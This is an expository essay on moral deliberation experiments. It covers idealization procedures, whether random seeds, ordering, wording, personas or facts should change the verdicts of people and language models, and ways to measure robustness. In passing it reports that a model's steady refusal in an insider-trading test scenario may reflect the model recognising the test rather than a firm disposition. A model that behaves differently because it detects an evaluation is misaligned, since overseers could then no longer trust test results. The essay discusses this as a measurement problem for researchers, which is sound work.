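# Which Changes Count as Slight in Moral Deliberation Experiments

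## What is perturbed in a moral deliberation experiment?

An idealization procedure turns the present values of a person or group into the values they would hold under improved conditions, such as more information, more time to think or fewer contradictions. Philosophers use such procedures to define what is good for someone, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed one as the goal to give a very capable machine. In a moral deliberation experiment, researchers run something like a small idealization procedure, in which people or a computer model deliberate, and record the final verdict. They then make one deliberate change, called a *perturbation*, and run the procedure again to see whether the verdict changes.

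### Three idealization procedures

Philosophers who hold *ideal advisor* theories ask what a fully informed version of a person would advise their actual self to want. They consider the informed self because people can want things that would do them no good, as when someone mistakes a glass of bleach for water and wants to drink it. They ask what that self would advise, rather than what it would want, because a fully informed person lacks some wants that the actual person ought to have. For example, someone who already knows when the film starts has no wish to look it up. On the web forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace the underlying idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. They also give Peter Railton's 1986 version, in which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

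The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to humanity. He proposed that a superintelligent machine should first work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together. It should then act on the wishes that agree. On a later wiki page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he and other editors gave more extreme conditions, under which people would know everything the machine knows, think as fast as it does, and know themselves perfectly.

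In *reflective equilibrium*, a method John Rawls named, a person with ordinary knowledge adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases to each other until they fit. Suppose a city council wants to close a branch library and spend the money on a shelter for forty homeless families. One resident believes that public money should go where the need is greatest, which favours the shelter. She also believes that a council that promised a neighbourhood its library may not break that promise when money runs short. She can narrow the principle, so that need decides only among the options still open to the city, or she can give up the judgment about the promise.

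The method does not determine which of the two she gives up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a general version of this problem for idealization. Different procedures, each a fair reading of "improved conditions", may yield different values, with no basis for choosing between them. More information may not settle the matter, because someone who learns the same things in a different order may end up with different values. Consulting the person's own views about how to reflect helps only if those views are settled, and they often conflict. Asking which procedure the idealized self would choose is circular, since we must pick a procedure to know who that self is. Carlsmith leaves open that the reasonable procedures might converge anyway, or agree on enough to be useful.

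How much it matters if the procedure fails to converge depends on what the procedure is for. If the idealized verdict is what makes something good for a person, two conflicting verdicts leave no fact about what is good for that person. If the procedure is only a way of finding out what the person values, conflicting verdicts are more like conflicting measurements, and one can try to pool them. crazy88 and the co-author treat coherent extrapolated volition as a way of finding out what a person values. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths of development, and letting those versions vote and trade.

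Yudkowsky named part of this problem in his 2004 essay. He used *spread* for cases in which a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, intractable or random. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, your volition has not spread. It has spread if you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one, depending on variables that are truly random, fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute. He distinguished this from *muddle*, where a volition contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Because of spread, the machine in his design should leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and should need less certainty to prevent something than to bring something about. If the chaos is too great, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

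Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and declared his essay obsolete in its own text, so spread is only a working notion. Still, it is close to what an experimenter can measure. A deliberation's outcome has spread if it is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no" given the same starting values and information. Carlsmith's worry also covers the choice among procedures. Yudkowsky recognized that question too, and left open whether different starting definitions of volition would lead to the same final one.

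### One run, and then another

In an experiment on the library case, the opening question is whether the city may close a branch library to fund a shelter for forty homeless families. The experimenter then adds considerations, such as these four. The families are sleeping in cars and winter is near. The branch is the only place in the neighbourhood where children without internet at home can do their homework. The council promised at the last election to keep the branch open. Another library is a bus ride away.

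A deliberator then works through the list, deciding what each point counts for, answering objections and revising. The deliberator may be one person, a group in discussion, or a language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word (or piece of a word) from a list of probabilities. After a fixed number of steps, or when it has no more to add, the deliberator gives a verdict of yes or no, or rates how acceptable the closure is. This verdict or rating is the *endpoint*, and one pass from opening question to endpoint is a *run*.

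Then the experimenter makes one change and repeats the run. People cannot deliberate twice from the same start, because they remember the first time, so researchers usually assign different people at random to different versions and compare the groups. A language model can start afresh any number of times, but a single pair of runs is still weak evidence. If a model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 runs on identical text, a *verdict rate* of 70 per cent, two runs taken at random will disagree about 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). This background disagreement is the *noise floor*, and an experimenter who ignores it will mistake chance for an effect of the perturbation.

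Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six language models on standard moral dilemmas, repeating every trial three times. In the solo condition, a model considered a dilemma alone and rated the moral acceptability of the disputed action from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Each copy had to build on the conversation, reconsider where warranted, and end every round with a rating. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

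Groups were more willing than lone models to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. The shift came from personal dilemmas, where somebody has to do the harm directly. In those dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group (a coefficient of 0.594 on the log-odds scale), while impersonal dilemmas showed no significant change. The two conditions differed in the procedure itself, so the result is a small, concrete example of Carlsmith's worry. Thinking alone and thinking with others are both reasonable ways to reflect, and here they led to different ratings. Yudkowsky had preferred reflection that involves other people. He wanted the extrapolation to include people's interactions with one another, and to avoid the person one would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell.

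### Five changes to the library case

The perturbations compared from here on leave the procedure alone and alter its input or its conditions. They fall into five classes.

| Perturbation class | One run | The other run |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The model's random choices start from one number | The same text, with a different starting number |
| Order | The families' need comes first, the council's promise third | The promise comes first, the need third |
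| Wording | "May the city close the branch?" | "Must the city keep the branch open?" |
| Persona or assumptions | The deliberator starts as a utilitarian, who judges acts by total welfare | The deliberator starts as a defender of promises |
| Facts | Forty families need the shelter | Thirty-nine families need it; or forty do, and a bequest requires that the building stay a library |

A *seed* is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so a new seed changes nothing that a deliberator could read. Swapping two considerations changes their order but not their wording. If either change alters the endpoint, the procedure shows *path dependence*, meaning that the result depends on the route as well as on the values and information that went in. This looks like a fault when chance determined the route.

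The change of wording makes the answers easy to misscore. "Yes" to the first question is equivalent to "no" to the second, because the city may close the branch exactly when it has no duty to keep it open. An experimenter who only compares the share of "yes" answers will find a large effect even when a deliberator has given the same verdict twice.

A new persona, unlike a new order, changes what an idealization procedure starts from, which is a person's present values. A utilitarian and a defender of promises have different values. The two changes of fact are both short edits, a number in one case and a sentence in the other. But one family fewer leaves nearly all of the need in place, whereas the bequest adds a new reason against closing, perhaps a decisive one.

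### What researchers have perturbed so far

No published experiment seems to perturb a whole many-step moral deliberation in these ways and compare the endpoints. The evidence comes mostly from single verdicts and from short discussions like those Keshmirian and colleagues studied.

In single-verdict experiments, a model reads a case and judges it at once. The dilemmas in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) come from an online community where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had a language model rewrite each story by cutting a sentence, altering a trivial detail, changing the narrator's point of view, or adding a line meant to shift the blame. They also varied how they prompted the model under test for its judgment. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories, found the core conflict intact in all of them, and passed 94 on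 every test. This check matters because a rewrite that alters the conflict should be classed as a change of fact.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) took a published scenario that tests whether an AI system will commit insider trading and altered it one feature at a time. The changes covered the names of the system, its company, its manager and the stock, as well as the formatting, the names of the software tools, and the wording. Each model gave 300 responses to each variant. The changes severely affected the verdicts of the four models that engaged with the scenario. A model's steady refusal is harder to interpret, because it may come from a firm disposition against insider trading or from training that taught the model to recognise this particular test. In the second case, similar changes to an unfamiliar dilemma might still alter the model's verdicts.

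Some longer processes come closer to reflection on values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started from an empty prompt, drafted a version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Each did three runs under each of three instructions, which were to do as it liked, to make itself happier, and to make itself better, for 54 runs in all. Two models made by Anthropic declared themselves finished in every run. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 11 per cent of its runs, and in one run that Stroganov extended by hand it was still elaborating its prompt at the 101st version. For most models, the instruction mattered less than which model it was, though Grok-4 tended to stop under the first two instructions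 and continue under the third.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and survived long rewriting. This is limited evidence of stable values, because Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models then behaved. The finding about stopping bears more directly on perturbation experiments. If a process never settles, the experimenter has to choose where it ends, and any comparison of endpoints depends on that choice.

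The closest match to the missing experiment concerns public policy. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) built committees of five language-model agents that argued for 20 rounds and then chose among three options. The 12 scenarios covered subjects such as immigration, health and climate. In one set of tests, they removed randomness by running a small model on a single machine and always taking the most probable next word, so exact repeats gave identical results. They then wrote 20 versions of each scenario (the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes) and checked by hand that every number, option and constraint stayed the same. The final recommendation often changed from version to version.

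To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues recorded the committee's average preference among the three options after each round. They calculated *D*(*t*), the mean distance between pairs of runs at round *t*, and defined λ as the slope of log *D*(*t*) over rounds 3 to 20. A positive λ means that the runs move apart exponentially. They also measured λ for committees on a commercial service, with the text fixed and the randomness setting at zero, a setting at which many users expect near-identical output. In one health scenario, λ was 0.022 for five copies of one model, 0.054 when the copies had distinct roles, and 0.095 when the committee mixed different models without roles. Over those 17 steps, the distance between runs would grow by factors of roughly 1.5, 2.5 and 5.

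They also compared full deliberation, in the chance-free setting, with a one-shot version in which the agents judged independently. The one-shot committees were often, though not always, less fragile, especially in the scenarios where deliberation was most fragile. On the commercial service, cutting the record of earlier arguments that the agents could see from 15 to 3 reduced the divergence in all four scenarios tested. Agents seem to enlarge small differences when they keep reusing their own earlier arguments. If moral reflection works the same way, the single-verdict studies understate how far a long deliberation can diverge, but nobody has tested this on moral dilemmas.

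In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged a model's internal state at chosen points in the same kind of committee. Where the leading candidate for the next word was only just ahead of the runner-up, 604 of 5,120 nudges changed the text within the next ten words or word-pieces. Where it was far ahead, none of 2,560 did. A new seed can have a similar effect by chance, since it may select the runner-up when the two candidates are close. The researchers then ran 15 of the altered conversations to the end. All 15 stayed different in wording, four showed a changed preference or decision, and three ended with a different final decision. Because they had selected cases in which the text had already changed, all from one small model and one scenario, three in fifteen is not an estimate of how often a stray word changes the final decision.

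## What makes a change slight?

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai made small changes to their model's internal state while leaving the committee's briefing unchanged, and a few of these changes altered the final decision. This does not by itself show that the committee failed a test, because a change can be slight in one respect and large in another. In the library case, we can ask how much of the text an edit changes, how much of the meaning it changes, how likely the new version is to be the true one, and how much the edit bears on the reasons for and against closing the branch.

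### Four measures of size

Changes to the text are the easiest to measure. A program can count the fewest words one must add, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. By that count, retelling the whole library story in new words is about as large as an edit can be, though it keeps every reason. Changing "the council promised to keep the branch open" to "the council never promised to keep the branch open" adds only one word, but it removes one of the two reasons for keeping the branch open.

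To measure how close two texts are in meaning, researchers often use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained program assigns to a text so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists on a scale from −1 to 1. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 1,000 short moral cases and asked for a list of the morally relevant features in each. They then repeated the request with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added as a distraction. The feature lists from the clean and distracted versions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model.

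Those figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, so Kilov and colleagues made 500 pairs of largely unrelated cases. Each model's lists for these pairs still had an average similarity between 0.57 and 0.69, so in practice the scale starts at about 0.6. A much weaker model scored at or below that level under several distractions, which shows that the measure can detect a collapse.

The similarity measure may not detect the loss of a single reason. Kilov and colleagues matched each feature in one list with its closest counterpart in the other and averaged the scores. Suppose a model lists six features of the library case, and a distraction makes it drop the bequest that requires the building to stay a library. The other five features match perfectly, at 1.0, and the bequest's closest match scores 0.6. The average is 0.93, far above the floor, although the missing feature may decide the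 case. Most models did list more or fewer features when distracted, and Kilov and colleagues concede that these differences might be moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

Likelihood depends on what we know as well as on the two texts. An experimenter knows a run's starting values and circumstances only roughly. Suppose the council counted forty families, with a standard error of two. If the errors follow a normal curve, a true number of thirty-nine is 88 per cent as likely as forty, while forty is more than 250,000 times as likely as thirty. If the verdict is "yes" at forty and "no" at thirty-nine, we do not know the right verdict for the real city, however good the deliberation was. Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers this case, since the true number is fixed but unknown to us.

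By the same measure, a change of starting values can be tiny. If we can't tell after an hour's interview whether a resident cares more about total welfare or about keeping promises, the two starting points are equally likely, even though they favor opposite verdicts.

An edit bears on the reasons if it adds, removes, strengthens or weakens something that counts for or against a verdict. Kilov and colleagues tried to add only details that did none of this. They had a language model write the details in, and kept a new version only if its share of morally loaded words had fallen, according to a published dictionary. For a harder test, they asked for details that could matter morally in other circumstances but not in the case at hand. Two experts then checked a sample and, after 30 cases, agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. A dictionary could not have settled this, because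 a fact's relevance depends on the case. For example, a bequest that would matter if it concerned the library in question is irrelevant if it concerns the museum across the street.

| Edit to the library case | Text | Meaning | Likelihood | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retell the whole story in new words | Nearly every word | Almost no change | Same facts, so equally likely | No change |
| Put an unrelated conversation before it | Hundreds of words | A new topic, but the same case | Same facts, so equally likely | No change |
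| Forty families become thirty-nine | One word | Almost no change | 88 per cent as likely | Need falls a little |
| The resident cares most about promises, not welfare | A few words | A moderate change | Equally likely, if the interview left it open | Every reason gets a new weight |
| Add the bequest | One clause | A small change | Unlikely, unless someone has found a will | May decide the case |

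An experimenter can't avoid choosing among these measures by calling an edit slight when it barely moves the endpoint, because any edit that moved the verdict would then count as large and no procedure could fail the test. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, one model broke the rules in none of its responses under certain company names and in 88.7 per cent of them under other variants. Measured by effect, a new company name would be an enormous edit. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the verdicts on 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas survived small surface edits but flipped when the story's point of view changed. This is a finding about the models only because the researchers had other grounds for thinking that neither edit changed the conflict.

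Experimenters can use an edit's effect on *other* deliberators without circularity, as long as they use it to judge whether the test is hard. Kilov and colleagues require that a perturbation used as a stress test leave the moral structure of the case unchanged and be plausibly capable of disturbing a model, because withstanding a change that could disturb nobody is no achievement. To meet the second requirement, they took their emotional stories and irrelevant details from earlier experiments. They checked separately that the cases kept their moral content.

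### Invariance, continuity and sensitivity

People who say that a verdict should be "robust" may mean any of three things. Let *x* be everything that goes into a run, and *p*(*x*) the rate of the verdict "yes, close the branch".

*Invariance* under a class of perturbations means that *p*(*t*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) for every perturbation *t* in the class, so the rate must not change at all. With a finite number of runs, an experimenter can check only that the two rates differ no more than rates from repeated batches on unchanged input do. Invariance doesn't require a measure of how large a perturbation is. If the class includes all changes of wording, the rate must stay the same whether one synonym is swapped or the whole story is retold.

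*Continuity* means that a small change produces at most a small movement. One way to write it is |*p*(*x′*) − *p*(*x*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *d* is a distance between the two inputs and *L* is the most movement allowed per unit of distance. The measure of size matters here because *d* has to be one of the four measures above or a mixture of them. *L* has to be stated too. Families come in whole numbers, so without a stated limit an experimenter could call any jump in *p* between thirty-nine and forty families "small enough".

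The limit on how far a slight change may move a verdict cannot be arbitrarily strict. Suppose the verdict rate is 70 per cent with forty families in need and zero with none, since nobody would close a library for an empty shelter. The rate must then rise by an average of 1.75 points per family, which makes a limit of one point per family impossible to meet. If a deliberator always gives the same answer to the same input, and says "yes" at forty families and "no" at zero, then at some number in between, adding a single family must change her answer. It is therefore reasonable to require continuity in a rating or a verdict rate, but not in a firm yes or no.

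*Sensitivity* requires that if *x′* differs from *x* by a reason strong enough to alter the balance, the endpoint *p* moves in the direction of that reason. For example, adding the bequest should lower the share of "yes". But if a resident's case for closing is overwhelming, a weak new objection may rightly leave her at 100 per cent.

A procedure can meet one of these demands and fail another. One that always answers "yes" is perfectly invariant and continuous but has no sensitivity. The same is true of one that tosses a coin, since its verdict rate is 50 per cent whatever the input. Kilov and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark, where a model that returned the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score. They treat invariance as necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. Continuity is weaker than invariance. If each of twenty rewordings moves the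 verdict rate by one point in the same direction, a continuity limit may allow every step, even though the rate has changed by twenty points in total and the reasons have stayed the same.

The hard part is deciding whether an edit should change a model's judgment. An experimenter who classes the bequest as an irrelevant detail will mark down the models that noticed it. She also can't rely on what changes people's judgments. The experiments in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) use variations known to flip human moral judgments, and the psychological research behind them found that people respond both to how closely they are related to those affected and to how the outcome is framed. Many moralists would count the relationship as a reason to judge differently, but few would count the framing as one.

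### The argument from arbitrariness

Why ask for invariance at all? The usual thought is that a verdict which depends on something arbitrary cannot tell a person what to do. Spelled out for idealization procedures, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An idealized verdict has authority for a person because it expresses that person's values under better conditions.
2. Factor *F* belongs neither to that person's values nor to what makes the conditions better.
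3. So a verdict that turns on *F* lacks that authority.

A verdict depends on a factor *F* if changing only *F* would have led the same procedure to a different verdict. Suppose a resident concludes "close the branch" when she hears about the families first, and "keep it" when she hears about the promise first. If her values don't favor one order over the other, and neither order provides better conditions for deliberation, neither verdict has authority over her.

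The argument counts equally against both verdicts. *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors* (Königs, 2020) makes this point in a debate about experiments on harm. If people condemn killing by pushing but accept killing by a switch, and the difference is irrelevant, then their acceptance depends on an irrelevant factor as much as their condemnation does. Anyone who wants to keep one response and discard the other needs a further argument. Likewise, the resident cannot tell from the flip alone which of her two verdicts to give up.

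Premise 1 is open to doubt because a verdict can have authority without expressing anyone's values. If equally needy families agree to let a council draw lots among them, the result binds them because they agreed to the draw, though it expresses nobody's values. A person could likewise commit herself to whatever a particular deliberation produces, even if accidents affect the result. But few defenders of idealization have this in mind. They recommend deliberation as a way to find out what someone really cares about, and a person who only needed a result she had agreed to be bound by could toss a coin instead.

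The premise is milder if the procedure only measures what the resident values. A slightly inaccurate thermometer is still useful, and a verdict rate that falls from 70 to 67 per cent when *F* changes still favours closing the branch. On this reading, the verdict should lose authority in proportion to how much *F* moves it.

Premise 2 needs a separate defence for each factor. It is plausible for a seed but hard to believe for a persona, since a different persona comes with different values. Some factors can also become part of a person's values, as chance does for a resident who likes to let it settle close calls. And *F* has to act after the starting point is fixed. Someone's present values depend on where she was born, how wealthy her parents were and which teachers she had. None of these is a moral reason for closing a library, but if they disqualified her values, she would have none left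 to idealize.

In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton argues that a belief can depend on an irrelevant factor without coming from a defective process. She imagines an experimenter who makes her angry and then gives her a moral case to judge. The anger makes the task feel important, so she weighs the victim's suffering and the injustice carefully and concludes that the main character did wrong. If the experimenter had put her in a cheerful mood instead, she would have daydreamed about the weekend and answered that the action was probably fine. Her judgment depends on the anger, but she based it on what she noticed about the case, and she is justified in holding it. Irrelevant factors may also direct attention to some of the evidence and away from the rest.

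Suppose a model examines the council's promise at length under one random seed and skims past it under another. The possibility of the careless run doesn't make the careful one worse, but this defends a single verdict better than it defends the procedure that produced it. An idealization procedure is supposed to ensure careful deliberation in every run. If the seed determines whether the model looks properly at the promise, some runs never reach the better conditions that premise 1 mentions, and the procedure is at fault even when a particular verdict is sound.

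If both runs were careful and considered everything but still disagreed, perhaps the resident has no single idealized verdict. Closing the branch and keeping it open may express her values equally well, in which case the order of the considerations only determined which of two good answers each run reached. One might argue that this is no more a failure of deliberation than picking one of two identical tins from a shelf is a failure of reason.

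The reply has some force, but it answers only part of the argument. Even if neither endpoint is a mistake, an experimenter who reports one of them as *the* verdict goes wrong, because the resident's values permit both. Nor does divergence establish that the endpoints are equally good, since one run may have missed something. An experimenter could show each finished run the reasons the other relied on and let it continue. If one run then abandons its endpoint, there was an error. If neither does, the claim that both endpoints have authority becomes more credible.

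Accepting several endpoints also changes what should be invariant. Suppose 70 per cent of runs end in "yes" when the need comes first and 30 per cent when the promise does. The set of endpoints is the same in both cases, so someone who regards them as equally authoritative has no reason to object. But the 40-point shift is a serious problem for someone who takes the verdict rate as a sign of how strongly the resident's values favour closing. A procedure that cannot settle which good option to take can still reliably rule out others, so both people should object if a rewording produced an endpoint that no run had reached before, such as selling the building and giving the money to the mayor.

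### Who says that a factor is irrelevant?

To apply premise 2, somebody has to judge that *F* is not a reason. That is itself a moral judgment, and we wanted the procedure to help us find out which moral judgments to make. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, raises a similar objection to the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but would not push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Greene and Singer argued that people refuse to push because the harm is close-up and personal, that closeness is morally irrelevant, and that we should therefore distrust the refusal.

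Berker replies that the claim about relevance rests on philosophical reflection rather than experiment, and that opponents can make similar claims. A defender of rights may say that the willingness to push ignores a morally relevant factor, the separateness of persons. The old dispute between people who judge acts by their consequences and people who defend rights and duties then becomes a dispute about which factors are relevant, and no experiment has settled it.

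He also notices that whether a feature seems relevant depends on how it is described. Greene had used two descriptions for the same class of cases: "up close and personal", which sounds like an irrelevant feature of a harm, and "starting a new threat that seriously injures someone", which does not. In the library case, an experimenter might likewise delete "a line in an election leaflet" as background detail but hesitate to delete "a promise to the neighbourhood", even though both phrases describe the same thing.

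Königs separates factors inside a moral case, such as whether the victim is pushed, from factors external to it, such as the framing. Berker's difficulty is worst for perturbation experiments that change factors inside the case. For example, utilitarians and defenders of promises disagree about whether a promise counts for its own sake, but it would be strange for either to hold that a promise weighs more because someone mentioned it first. The difficulty still applies to external factors to some extent, because it takes judgment to decide whether a change of wording left the case the same.

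One answer is to use the deliberator's own reflective standard. Before any run, the experimenter asks the resident whether the order of the considerations should affect her verdict. If she says no and it does, the procedure has failed by her own standard, without appeal to anyone else's morality. This fits premise 1 well, since the authority was supposed to come from her values. The experimenter has to ask beforehand because a resident who has already reached "keep the branch" may find it obvious that promises should come first.

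Her standard may be unsettled, though, or it may depend on how the experimenter asks. It may also be bad. Someone who thinks the families' religion should count will class a change of religion as a change of reasons, and her procedure will pass a test of sensitivity by responding to it. That is the correct result if the aim is only to find out what she values, but if the aim is to find out what the city should do, it's a good reason not to let her decide which changes count as slight. Language models raise a further problem, because a model's statement that order is irrelevant may have little connection with what determines its verdicts.

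Another answer is to require invariance only where the main moral theories all imply that nothing relevant has changed. A utilitarian, a Kantian (who asks which principles everyone could act on) and a virtue ethicist can all accept that a new font gives the city no reason to close a library. They can also accept that the bequest gives it some reason not to, though the utilitarian may count only the effect on future donors. They will disagree about the edit to thirty-nine families, so this method does not require invariance there. Researchers already use rough versions of the method. Some ask two experts to check their edits, and in a study that Königs cites, researchers ran a pre-test to confirm that people typically regard ethnicity and nationality as irrelevant.

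Agreement among the main moral theories is a limited basis for calling a change slight. Somebody must decide which theories are the main ones, and all of them may share an error. Few changes may qualify. Even if everyone agrees that a factor is irrelevant, an experiment may change other things along with it. Greene and a colleague reported that distance alone weakens people's sense of obligation to help those in desperate need, but other researchers traced the effect to things that had varied with distance, such as how directly people learned of the need. People who accept that distance is irrelevant might still disagree about whether the change in such an experiment was slight.

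The remaining answer is to test only how a deliberator's verdicts fit together, without asking whether any of them is right. A deliberator who says that the city may close the branch and also that it must keep it open has contradicted herself, whatever the moral truth is. The structural test devised by Libert and colleagues works this way. Kilov and colleagues claim a related advantage for their method, which compares pairs of responses and needs no judge to say which is better. But only their scoring is neutral, because they still relied on experts to decide which details were irrelevant when they built the cases.

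Purely logical tests avoid Berker's problem but detect few errors. A deliberator who thinks that promises never matter, and says so every time, will pass them all. Richer structural tests detect more errors but are more likely to assume a disputed moral view. One seemingly harmless test requires that if helping forty families justifies closing the branch, helping fifty does too, other things being equal. Some philosophers would reject it because they deny that the number of people helped makes this kind of difference.

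The answers conflict in the case of a resident who sincerely believes that whoever raises a claim first deserves some priority, as people in a queue do. By her own standard, the order of the considerations may be a reason. It would not be a reason under any of the main theories, though she might pass a structural test of consistency. If the procedure is meant to work out *her* values, it should use her standard, provided she stated it before the run and still holds it after hearing the objections. If the procedure is meant to guide a machine that serves the whole city, no single resident's standard has that authority, and it is safer to impose the demands on which the main theories agree.

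## Should a different random seed be able to change the outcome?

Few people would say that a program's random seed gives a city any reason to close a library, so if any of the five changes should leave the verdict the same, a new seed should. But the seed doesn't control all the randomness in a language model's run, and making every run reach the same verdict doesn't necessarily make that verdict less arbitrary.

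### Where the randomness enters

At each step, a language model computes a score for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then converts the scores into probabilities, with the probability of token *i* proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *zᵢ* is its score and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting the user can choose. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal's *The Token Not Taken* (2026), four candidates have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first has a probability of 64 per cent at temperature 1, 87 per cent at 0.5 and 45 per cent at 2.

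To choose a token, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. Each candidate token occupies a section of that interval in proportion to its probability, and the program picks the candidate whose section contains the number. The numbers look random but come from a deterministic algorithm, and the seed sets its starting point. The same seed therefore produces the same tokens if the text, the model and the arithmetic also stay the same. A different seed produces different numbers, which may select a different token. Because the model uses each chosen token to compute the scores for the next one, a single different token can change everything after it.

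At temperature zero the program always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing at random. Shimao and colleagues got identical repeats this way, but in practice repeats often differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the open model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

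The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order. When the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In its speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a similar fix. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature zero as well.

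Most users still don't have such a fix. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same prompt giving different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch. Batching can't be the whole explanation, because according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), repeats can differ even with a fixed seed and one request at a time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may also replace the model without changing its name. On a commercial service, then, the verdict on the library could depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment, which is as poor a reason for it to change as a different seed.

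Rerunning a model on the same scenario changes its verdict in a small share of cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios three times each, with and without extra reasoning. Depending on the model and mode, the yes-or-no verdict varied on zero to seven of the scenarios, although three of the five models ran at temperature zero. Three repeats miss much of the variation, because a model that gives its less common verdict in one run out of ten will still give the same verdict all three times 73 per cent of the time. *Jagged Judges* (2026) used ten repeats and reports that 2 to 9 per cent of leading models' verdicts changed when only chance or a random string in the input differed.

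Ratings vary more than yes-or-no answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations to rate each version of its healthcare cases ten times. A typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the question. That is well above chance, but chance is higher than the 20 per cent a five-point scale might suggest. In ten random picks, the most common rating would account for about 38 per cent on average.

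### One verdict or one distribution?

Stability across seeds can mean that every run ends in the same verdict. A weaker standard lets runs differ, provided that the distribution of verdicts holds steady and the experimenter reports it. A model that answers "yes, close the branch" in 70 per cent of runs today and 70 per cent next month meets only the weaker standard.

A model's individual answers can change between runs while its average stance barely moves. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sent three models the same moral prompts again after days or weeks. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5 and 98.8 per cent of the time, while Luna, running at temperature 1, did so 85.6 per cent of the time. Yet Luna's average stance across the items moved by only 0.001, with an uncertainty of about 0.025 either way.

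For seeds, the weaker demand that the distribution of answers stay the same is still worth making. If the system stays the same and the experimenter draws seeds at random, only estimates of the distribution will change. But providers change their systems, and experimenters publish single runs, from which a reader can't tell whether a model that answered "yes" would do so 70 or 99 per cent of the time.

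Estimates from large batches also vary. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert and colleagues measured the same verdict rate in six batches of 300 runs each and found that it varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. If those figures are the gap between the highest and lowest batch, chance explains most of them, since six such batches would typically span about 7 points at a true rate of 50 per cent. If they are standard deviations, the upper end is far too large for chance, and the distribution itself was changing between batches.

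Libert and colleagues want more than a steady distribution. They score a model's *decisiveness* as *D* = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the verdict rate, and average it over versions of a scenario that differ in what is at stake. *D* is 1 if every run agrees, as with a model that always waits for a human, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The library model at 70 per cent would score 0.16. In a scenario about whether an assistant at a financial firm should explain its data policy or only link to it, six of nine models scored below 0.20, so their verdicts split about as evenly as the library model's or more so.

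How decisive a deliberation needs to be depends on its purpose. A 70 per cent rate is useful to someone measuring the resident's values, but the council must either close the branch or keep it open, so it needs to know whether the one answer it received would have been different on another try.

### Can chance settle a tie?

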